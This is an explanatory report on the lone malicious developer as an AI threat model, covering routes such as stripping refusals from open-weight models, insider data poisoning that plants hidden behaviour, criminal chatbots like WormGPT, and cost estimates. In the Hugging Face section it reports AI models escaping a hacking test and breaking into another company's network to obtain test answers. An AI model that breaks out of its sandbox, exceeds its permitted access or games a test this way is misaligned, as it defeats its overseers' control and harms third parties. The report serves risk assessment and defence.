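# The lone malicious developer as a threat model for advanced AI

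## What is a lone malicious developer, and how could one act?

A lone malicious developer is one person who, without direction from any group, builds, alters or sabotages an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make it do harm. Researchers and AI companies use this as a threat model, a description of who might attack, how and why, to help them choose defences. The threat is taken more seriously now because anyone can download AI models that are less than a year behind the best commercial ones, and one programmer can change what such a model does. It is still unclear how dangerous this makes a single person.

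### Who counts

A lone malicious developer differs from a careless one in intent. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, imagine a research team releasing a biology model in the hope of saving lives, only for someone else to use it to make weapons. They discuss recklessness alongside malice because both may cause the same damage. The remedies differ, though, because a careless team may respond to a warning or the prospect of a lawsuit, while a malicious person will treat both as obstacles.

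An ordinary user who asks a chatbot for help with a crime is malicious but uses the system as provided. The line between user and developer is blurry, since someone who writes elaborate software around a chatbot has built something. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts technical skill into five tiers: prompting through an existing interface, running one's own copy of a model, building tools around a model, changing the model itself, and making new scientific advances. The chatbot user is in the lowest tier, and developers start at the second.

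Zhang's smallest organisational unit is an individual or a cluster of two to four people who do every job themselves, and the scale rises from there to institutions of a hundred or more. That smallest unit is slightly too broad to define a lone developer, because even two conspirators can inform on each other. A lone developer may still read forums and borrow published code, so long as nobody else gives the orders. Terrorism researchers similarly use the related term "lone actor" for a person who plans and carries out an attack alone, whatever their social ties.

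Zhang summarises a five-tier ranking by RAND, an American research organisation, of those who might steal a model from an AI company. The second-lowest tier is one competent individual with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Insiders, who may be a single employee, are in the middle tier with crime syndicates. States are at the top of the scale, where the two highest tiers cover the world's leading cyber institutions.

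AI companies are less specific about the attackers they fear. In April 2026, Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and copied out every description of an attacker. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Anthropic's to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, and the start-up Magic's to a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. Individuals and small teams are mostly mentioned together. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models a lone person could download and alter, have published little comparable material.

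### Weights, safeguards and access

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of simple, connected calculating units. During training, software adjusts the strength of the connections until the output improves. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, for example to make a general model better at reading X-rays. It needs far less computing.

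Developers add safeguards to stop a model from helping people cause harm. They build some of these into the weights by training the model to decline certain requests. Others, such as account monitoring and filters on questions and answers, run as separate software on the provider's computers.

A hosted model runs on its provider's machines and customers reach it through an account, so the provider can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Whoever downloads it can run it without the provider's filters and monitoring, and can fine-tune away the trained refusals to produce what users call an uncensored model. The developer cannot take the release back. Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy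 elsewhere. They estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the gap as only several months.

### Four routes

A person could train a model from scratch. Suppose a well-paid engineer spends her savings on rented chips and trains a small model to find weaknesses in the control software of a particular industry. She has no safeguards to remove because she never added any. But she can't afford to train a model on the scale of leading systems, so one person working this way can only build something narrow or weak.

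An attacker can avoid the cost of training a model by altering an open-weight one, since the original developer has already paid for the training. For example, a laboratory technician with a grudge could download a strong general model, fine-tune it until it stops refusing, and ask it about matters that a hosted model would decline to discuss. Zhang places direct work on weights on the fourth of five skill tiers. That may overstate the barrier in practice, because once one skilled person has published an altered copy, everyone else only needs to download it.

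A malicious developer can also build a harmful tool on a hosted model. For example, a fraudster who can program could open a paid account and write software that passes personal details to the model, collects the tailored messages it produces and sends them to thousands of victims. He can use the strongest models on the market without access to their weights, but every request passes through the computers of a company that can read it and cut him off.

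The remaining route is sabotage by an insider, a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, such as an employee or contractor. For example, an engineer at an AI company could slip tainted examples into the training data so that the finished model writes faulty code for one particular customer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish attacks that make a model worse, which routine performance tests should reveal, from attacks that plant a hidden behaviour, which are much harder to find. Insiders have an advantage in both, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out, because they begin with valid credentials and know the systems. It cites a press report of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a training run. The company's own unreleased models may increase the threat. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026)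 lists them as an amplifier of traditional insider threats.

These routes overlap somewhat. An insider might copy the weights instead of corrupting them, and could then alter the copy as someone would alter an open-weight model, but starting from a more capable one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. An outsider can sometimes corrupt a company's model too. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who, acting alone, planted text on public websites that later ended up in a company's training data.

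### Where the idea came from

Pistono and Yampolskiy observed in *Unethical Research* (2016) that hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make a machine safe, but none, to their knowledge, dealt with how somebody might design a malevolent one. They separated harm through error from "intentional malice in design" and listed eleven kinds of people and groups who might attempt it. Several are organisations, such as armies, governments, corporations and doomsday cults. Others are individuals, including a depressed person seeking death by AI and a psychopath who wants a place in the history books. The list describes motives but gives no evidence that anyone on it had tried. Their remark about open code has held up better. They wrote that wide distribution might let people without much technical skill convert a safe AI product into a malevolent one, although it would also let more people look for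 flaws.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, shifted attention from the designer's motives to the number of potential attackers. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They argued that AI systems can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, that extra copies cost little, and that software spreads quickly. More people could therefore carry out a given attack, each could repeat it more often, and targets that were once not worth the trouble would become worth it. They expected low-skilled individuals to gain abilities that had previously required expertise. They also thought people might become more willing to attack, because automation lets attackers stay anonymous and keep their distance from the victim. These were forecasts for a world without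 adequate new defences, based on general properties of the technology and on invented scenarios.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause devastation, even if almost everybody else is harmless. If *n* people have access and each has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a million people and a one-in-a-million chance each, that is about 63 per cent; with ten million people, it is above 99.99 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative. The disagreement is over *p*, which has to cover the wish, the ability and the success of the attempt, so a sceptic can accept the formula and still hold that *p* is minute. The example Hendrycks and colleagues give fits this view. In 2023 someone set up an AI agent named ChaosGPT with instructions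 to destroy humanity, and it was not remotely able to.

### Judging how likely an attack is

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a disciplined way to assess this kind of worry. Researchers name a system X and a malicious use Y, then collect three sorts of evidence: plausibility, performance and observed use (hence "PPOu").

Assessing plausibility means finding out whether X can do Y at all, even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to elicit the harmful behaviour. One success shows that X can do Y, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a better prompt, an added tool or some fine-tuning might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem and suggest leaving a safety margin.

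Performance is how well, how reliably and how cheaply a model does a task. Researchers measure it with standard test questions, controlled experiments and comparisons with other tools. They are most interested in uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with another tool, such as a search engine. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to name potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it did not compare the chatbot with other tools. Later studies that did measure uplift had mixed results. Even good experiments rely on volunteers, who may behave very differently from a person with a real grievance.

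Observed use is evidence of whether people do Y with X, who they are and how often they do it. It comes from providers' monitoring, journalism and incident databases. It is the only kind of evidence that doesn't require guessing what attackers want, and such guesses can be wrong. In the 1980s, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the problem that arose was criminals using encryption to hide. However, observed use misses people who successfully hide what they do, and the cases that are discovered may differ from those that aren't.

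This framework is harder to apply to the lone developer for two reasons. First, the attacker can change X. Goldstein and Sastry therefore advise testing variants without guardrails, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did something like this with the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company reported that its adversarially fine-tuned versions stayed below its "high" capability threshold, at which it requires stronger protection. Second, no provider is watching when a person runs an altered model at home, so use is least likely to be observed where safeguards are weakest. A short list of known cases is therefore poor evidence that few people have tried.

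### Four conditions for an attack

Likelihood also depends on the attacker, and a lone attack has to meet four conditions at once.

- **Intent.** The person must want to do harm and go on wanting it for as long as the work takes.
- **Skill.** This is really two things, which Zhang keeps apart: competence with AI and knowledge of the field in which the harm will occur. Somebody who can fine-tune a model may know no biology, and it is an empirical question how much of the gap the model itself can fill.
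- **Access.** The person needs a model, its weights or a post inside a company, together with enough computing power and money, and any physical materials the attack calls for. Access controls are the rules and technical barriers that decide who may use a model, its weights or computing power.
- **Escaping notice.** Providers, employers, sellers, friends and the police must all fail to spot the plan, or fail to act on it, until the harm is done.

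The chance that a particular person meets all four conditions is the chance of intent, times the chance of skill given intent, times the chance of access given both, times the chance of escaping notice given the other three. Multiplying population-wide averages instead will overstate the danger if the people who most want to do harm are less able than average. AI could also supply the missing skill, in which case estimates based on past experience will be too low. Even someone who meets all four conditions will succeed only if the model is capable enough and the victim's defences fail.

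Each route makes some conditions easier to meet and others harder. Training a model from scratch hides the work from any model provider but takes the most skill and money. Building a tool on a hosted model takes modest skill, but the provider can monitor the work. An insider has excellent access but is easier to detect, because they have colleagues, their activity is logged and their employer knows who they are. Someone who alters an open-weight model on their own machine needs nobody's permission and leaves no record with a provider. They are limited mainly by what the best downloadable model can do.

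## What harmful AI have individuals built so far?

Individuals have built chatbots for fraudsters, programs that attack websites and a search engine for exposing political opponents. The known harms are fraud, stolen data and disrupted services. The only publicly known case of one person building AI for mass killing is a 2023 experiment that had no chance of working. Most of these people wrote software around a model that a company had already trained, and did little or no work on the model itself.

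### Early experiments and criminal chatbots

ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity, appeared in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its anonymous creator only entered goals into a freely available program that runs a hosted model through a task step by step. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win people over, but could not make long-term plans or hack computers. It caused no known harm. The creator publicised the project, so nobody had to track it down, and it may have been a stunt.

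WormGPT was released in June 2023. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, one user made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, a free open-weight model, on malicious code, compromised business emails and templates for phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. He sold access through the messaging service Telegram for $70 to $5,600. Two months after the release, a journalist revealed his identity, and he wiped the channel, complaining of the attention. How much his customers stole is unknown.

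Xanthorox, which security companies began writing about in April 2025, also appears to be one person's work. The seller ran a public YouTube channel, a Telegram channel with more than 600 followers and a Discord server where customers paid in cryptocurrency. He offered help with phishing, malicious code and deepfakes, at first for $200 a month and later for $300. He had sold at least 13 subscriptions by the time Scientific American reported on Xanthorox. Thirteen one-month subscriptions at the lower price would have brought in $2,600.

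Some security blogs called Xanthorox the first AI built from scratch for crime, but nobody the magazine interviewed could confirm this. The seller admitted on Telegram that he was short of hardware and was using versions of Claude and DeepSeek, two existing models. The only evidence that his product works is his own claims and screen recordings. In one recording, a user asks how to make a nuclear weapon and gets information that has long been in college textbooks.

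Experts disagreed about how seriously to take Xanthorox. Yael Kishon of the security company KELA had seen no talk of it on other crime forums. Daniel Kelley of SlashNext, who wrote the first blog post about it, thought it was more effective than WormGPT, and the seller then cited his post in the online shop as if it were an endorsement. Sales don't prove that the tool works, because, as Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos points out, scammers often cheat other would-be scammers. He thinks AI has mostly helped criminals launch familiar attacks in much greater numbers.

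### Attack tools built with hosted models

Police in Tokyo have accused several teenagers of using AI to write attack programs. On 6 July 2026 they arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of cancelling other people's subscriptions to Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. According to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*, police allege that he found a weakness in the system, used OpenAI's ChatGPT to create a program and cancelled 46,812 accounts in under four hours on 4 November 2025. He allegedly carried on after the company tried to block him.

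Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the operator suspended the service for more than a month while it repaired its systems and refunded customers. The company went to the police in November, and investigators identified the boy from communication records. They first arrested him in June 2026, on suspicion of logging in through another user's account. Police say he has admitted the allegations.

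ChatGPT may have contributed less than the headlines suggest and merely sped up an attack that the boy could already carry out. He had taught himself to program in primary school. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts*, he told police that he had written the source code himself, turned to ChatGPT because the code ran slowly, and then finished the program in a different language. He said he had no grudge against the company and attacked it "because there were many accounts I could log into".

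In a similar case, police served an arrest warrant in December 2025 on a 17-year-old who allegedly took about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes, with a program he had made using ChatGPT. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). He may not have acted alone. In July 2026 police arrested an 18-year-old company employee over an attack on the same chain, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026).

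Another Tokyo case involved a group. The Japan Times (2025) reported the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 who, police believe, used a self-made AI program to obtain about 2,500 mobile phone subscriptions. They allegedly sold the subscriptions for about ¥7.5 million in cryptoassets.

### Individuals in Anthropic's misuse reports

AI companies can see misuse that never reaches a court. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of what its investigators find. The case studies in Anthropic (2025) include a romance-scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

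The person in Anthropic's report who best fits the description of a lone malicious developer is a French-speaking hacktivist, meaning a hacker with a political cause. In spring 2026 the hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and companies that supply their software. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included donor details, student applications and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, which included people's political opinions.

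The hacker combined this material with data from other breaches, tens of millions of rows in all, and built a search engine that let visitors search by name for people linked to a political movement. Publishing personal details in this way, known as doxxing, exposes people to harassment. Anthropic says one person created the entire platform. The hacker did not alter Claude and ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that connect software to a customer's paid account.

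A single subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance system in Mali. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can compile a file on any phone number without a warrant. The consultant had a government client and so was not a lone malicious developer, but the case suggests how much one programmer can now build with a hosted model. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the finished platform because it runs on local models.

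Other individuals worked within loose criminal networks. One operator built a shop for stolen card records and an automated system for harvesting login details. Anthropic suspects this person of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion. In other cases it is hard to tell whether one person was responsible, because Anthropic uses "actor" for both individuals and groups.

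Anthropic argues that even lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Some evidence supports this. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. A year later, Anthropic had found a similar way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

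Anthropic estimates uplift from case studies of how fast, widely and deeply an attacker operated. It has no comparison group of similar hackers working without AI, so it can't show how much the French-speaking hacktivist would have managed anyway. It also acknowledges that no operation depended on an entirely new kind of technique, and that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. AI mostly supplied labour, which matters a great deal to someone working alone.

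### Motives and methods

Money and curiosity explain most of the cases. The table leaves out the three boys, who were a group, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate.

| Case | Apparent motive | Work on the model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Mass harm as a stated goal, possibly a stunt | Used a hosted model | Creator publicised it |
| WormGPT | Money | Fine-tuned an open-weight model | Open sales, then a journalist's investigation |
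| Xanthorox | Money and status | Used existing models; any alteration is unconfirmed | Open sales |
| Bandai Channel | Curiosity | Used a hosted model | Company's complaint and communication records |
| Kaikatsu Club | Curiosity | Used a hosted model | Police investigation |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Ideology | Used a hosted model | Anthropic's investigation |
| Malian consultant | Work for a state client | Used a hosted model to build a system that runs local ones | Anthropic's investigation |

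These motives are partly guesswork. Accounts of the Japanese suspects' motives come from their statements to police, and a suspect has good reason to describe an attack as a bit of fun. Xanthorox's seller described his work as educational in March. In April he called it a proof of concept because the press attention frightened him, and soon afterwards he boasted about the publicity.

Of the people in the table, only WormGPT's creator clearly altered a model, and none trained one from scratch. Hosted models are probably more attractive because they are stronger and need less work. Many people have published uncensored models, but that alone is not evidence that they wanted to hurt anyone.

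### Mass killing

Nobody in the table built a system capable of killing large numbers of people, and no other individual is publicly known to have done so. The people companies have reported to the police for violent chats were using chatbots as supplied and had not built their own.

The closest cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involve teams, institutions or people working for them. Its investigators describe five biological cases, including work on bird flu and on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The people involved were working scientists, several on state-supported projects, and their research could have served medicine as well as weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

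It also describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In Yemen, a cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets and order a detonation without a person's approval. The team tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. This AI was built to kill, but by several people preparing a battlefield weapon rather than by a lone developer. Anthropic could not verify their claimed funding from Russian state bodies.

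### An accident that resembled an attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its internal network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, but thought it might be a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. On that evidence, a lone malicious developer was a reasonable suspect.

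Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Staff had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and the models got out of the test environment and broke in to get the answers to the test. According to The Record, Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved and tightened its controls, which slowed its research. It also found that the models had entered four accounts on other services. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times,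 according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two representatives cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. But companies would have to report only certain serious incidents that occur outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A breach like this one, which began in a test, might not have to be reported.

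The breach shows the risk of inferring malice from damage. For several days, the victim could not tell a company's failed experiment from a deliberate attack. Without OpenAI's admission, the incident might have been publicly recorded as the work of an unknown criminal. The breach is weaker evidence of what one person could do, because OpenAI's models included a prototype that no outsider could obtain, and the models used substantial computing power to get out of the test environment.

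### Why the known cases are unrepresentative

Investigators catch careless people more easily than careful ones. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful people build harmful tools, and investigators catch half of the careless ones but only one in twenty of the careful ones. The public would then hear of 55 people, only five of them careful. These numbers are invented, but any similar difference in detection would make the typical builder look less competent than he is.

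The known cases seem to overrepresent developers who were easy to detect. WormGPT and Xanthorox came to light because their creators advertised them to find customers. The operator of a stolen-card shop left parts of his own infrastructure exposed. Anthropic observes, in discussing biological misuse, that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated people, since capable ones can present their work as legitimate research. A French-speaking hacktivist was harder to spot because he used stolen API keys, which mixed the attack with the ordinary traffic of the keys' owners.

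Some cases may never become public, for example when an employer deals with sabotage by staff in private. The cases that do become public are not a representative sample. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Journalists covered Xanthorox widely before anyone had shown that it worked. Counting published cases therefore doesn't reveal how many lone malicious developers there are or what share of them are dangerous.

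No individual is known to have carried out a large attack with AI they built. Because mass killing is harder to hide than fraud, this is fairly good evidence that no such attack has happened, although investigators could overlook AI's role in one. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has tried, since a failed attempt at home may leave no trace.

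## What does it cost one person to make or alter a capable model?

Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a lone malicious developer will almost certainly start from somebody else's model. Altered copies of open-weight models are free to download. Removing a model's refusals is cheap, and more than a thousand people and groups have published models altered this way. Teaching a model a dangerous skill that it lacked is much harder. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an attacker who could do this would have machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing.

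### Training from scratch

Researchers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26, although it labels both figures speculative. It is more confident in its estimates for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are smaller and have open weights. All four models came out in the summer of 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 probably took more operations to train.

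The table converts these figures into time and money, based on a high-end gaming card that does 10^14 useful operations a second and a rented data-centre chip that does four times as many for $2 an hour. These speeds and the rental price are round guesses, so the results are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

| Model | Training operations | Time on one gaming card | Cost on rented chips |
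|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-7B (2023) | 5 × 10^22 | 16 years | $70,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 170 years | $800,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1,600 years | $7 million |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 21,000 years | $90 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 years | $700 million |

At these prices, an engineer with $100,000 in savings could train something like Baichuan-7B, a Chinese model from June 2023. She would need about 70 times as much money to train gpt-oss-120b and 7,000 times as much to train Grok 4. Baichuan-7B scores 90 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one scale. gpt-oss-120b scores 141, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 158. Training methods have improved since 2023, so her model would be better than Baichuan-7B but still years behind the leading models.

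The costs in the table cover one successful training run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Training a leading model also takes specialists to keep tens of thousands of chips working together. Even a very rich person could hardly do this alone or keep it secret.

### Why whoever holds the weights can undo refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from a long first stage of training on text. Later training teaches it to refuse requests by adjusting the same weights, so further training can change that behavior. In the threat model of *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the attacker controls the data, aim and length of any training after release.

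Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge. If the original developer left dangerous material out of the training data, an uncensored copy may answer dangerous questions, but poorly.

Some strong open models refuse very little even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. The model refused none of them, so someone who wanted help with tasks like these would not need to remove any safeguards first.

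### Uncensored models on Hugging Face

The most detailed count of altered models comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the AI security company 10a Labs, searched Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything posted by 15 prolific producers. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages where people share a model or a dataset.

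The researchers then had GPT-5 sort the candidates, and it classed 12,360 as linked to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models, whose responses somebody had deliberately changed. Another 8,164 were compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 malicious datasets. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so the 12,360 repositories amount to roughly 0.6 per cent of the site.

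These counts are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgement, and one set of weights can appear in several repositories. The counts also exclude private collections and other websites. Most importantly, a person who alters a model at home to commit a crime has no reason to publish it, so he would not appear in the data.

At least 1,055 producers made the original models, and 61 per cent of them published only one. But 22 producers made 31 per cent of the originals, or about 49 each. One of them worked through 72 families of models in 79 days, nearly one family a day, which suggests that the work takes little time once somebody has a routine.

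It has also become easier. Until late 2025, a producer needed to understand how a model works internally. Then a programmer released a free tool that automates the job. Output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool has lowered the skill required for this task from near the top of Zhang's scale to near the bottom.

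Copying is more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and only 24 per cent of producers also repackage models. These copies make a model hard to withdraw. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, and other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

After the researchers had collected their data, one of the three big copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published. Garcia and colleagues argue that such removals achieve little, because further copies survive under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. This is probably true of popular models. But they did not measure how many of the 936 were still available elsewhere, and many obscure models could have no copies even if the average is 2.4.

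### Why most makers need not be malicious

People have many lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse requests. A security tester may need working attack code to check a client's network, and a novelist may want a convincing murderer. Some people want sexual fiction. Others dislike having a company decide what a model on their own computer will answer. OpenAI's researchers made an uncensored version of gpt-oss to find out how dangerous it could be, and did not release it.

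Some of the trade is openly commercial. The company Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer and sells access to it. One of the three biggest copying accounts belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. The 10a Labs team counted only 364 of them as uncensored copies.

The best evidence about use comes from 1,643 applications on the code-sharing website GitHub that rely on or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37 per cent of them, while security tools and document-processing programs make up 16 per cent each. An automated classifier labelled 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, such as those for fraud or writing malicious code. It labelled the rest as ambiguous, so some of those may also be harmful.

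The 25 per cent figure covers applications, so it is weak evidence about the people who alter models. Someone who alters a model may never learn what others build with it, so an innocent motive is only partly reassuring. At least one application built on Venice.ai's products was a clone of WormGPT.

Altered models also do not always comply with unsafe requests. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which found that uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of such requests.

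### Adding a skill the model lacked

OpenAI tested both kinds of alteration before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

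They removed the refusals first. With some further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability.

They then tried to make it better at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised questions, some from OpenAI's internal collections. They noted that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, where players break into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden code.

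The biology results improved substantially. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline. It still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, on one of four tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3.

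Most of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing requests and from its access to a web browser. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before the first stage of training, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained on the full amount. Wallace and colleagues thought an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring such data, but they did not test this.

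Training in hacking made almost no difference. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The altered model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Training on more hacking puzzles did not fix these general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks.

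These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers acknowledged using fairly small datasets and simple tools. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models they used for comparison, so they may have underestimated what those could do. Still, the attacker they imagined was much better equipped than most individuals, so the result is fairly reassuring about that one model.

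It is much weaker evidence about today's models. By April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, that scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, 11 points above gpt-oss-120b, and it has released stronger ones since. NIST, the American standards agency, reported how one of these, Kimi K3, performed in a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

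That is a striking change from the zero scores of 2025, although the simulated networks differ and the scores aren't directly comparable. No one appears to have published a worst-case fine-tuning study of an open model as strong as Kimi K3, so the abilities a skilled attacker could add to it are unknown.

The routes compare roughly as follows. The costs of removing refusals are inferred from what hobbyists manage to do, because the 10a Labs team did not publish any.

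| Task | Money | Hardware | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Tens of thousands of chips or more | A large expert team | Months |
| Add a skill to a strong open model | Up to millions of dollars | Rented data-centre chips | Expertise in AI and in the field of harm | Unpublished |
| Remove refusals from a small open model | Thousands of dollars at most | A gaming computer | Basic computing | Days or less |
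| Download an uncensored copy | Nothing | A gaming computer or good laptop | Ability to install software | Hours or less |

### How far downloadable models are behind

The best open models largely set the limit on what a lone developer can get. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 they were on average four months behind the best closed models. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Under a stricter rule, where the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months. Epoch had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

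Later figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

Open models seem to lag somewhat further behind the frontier in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

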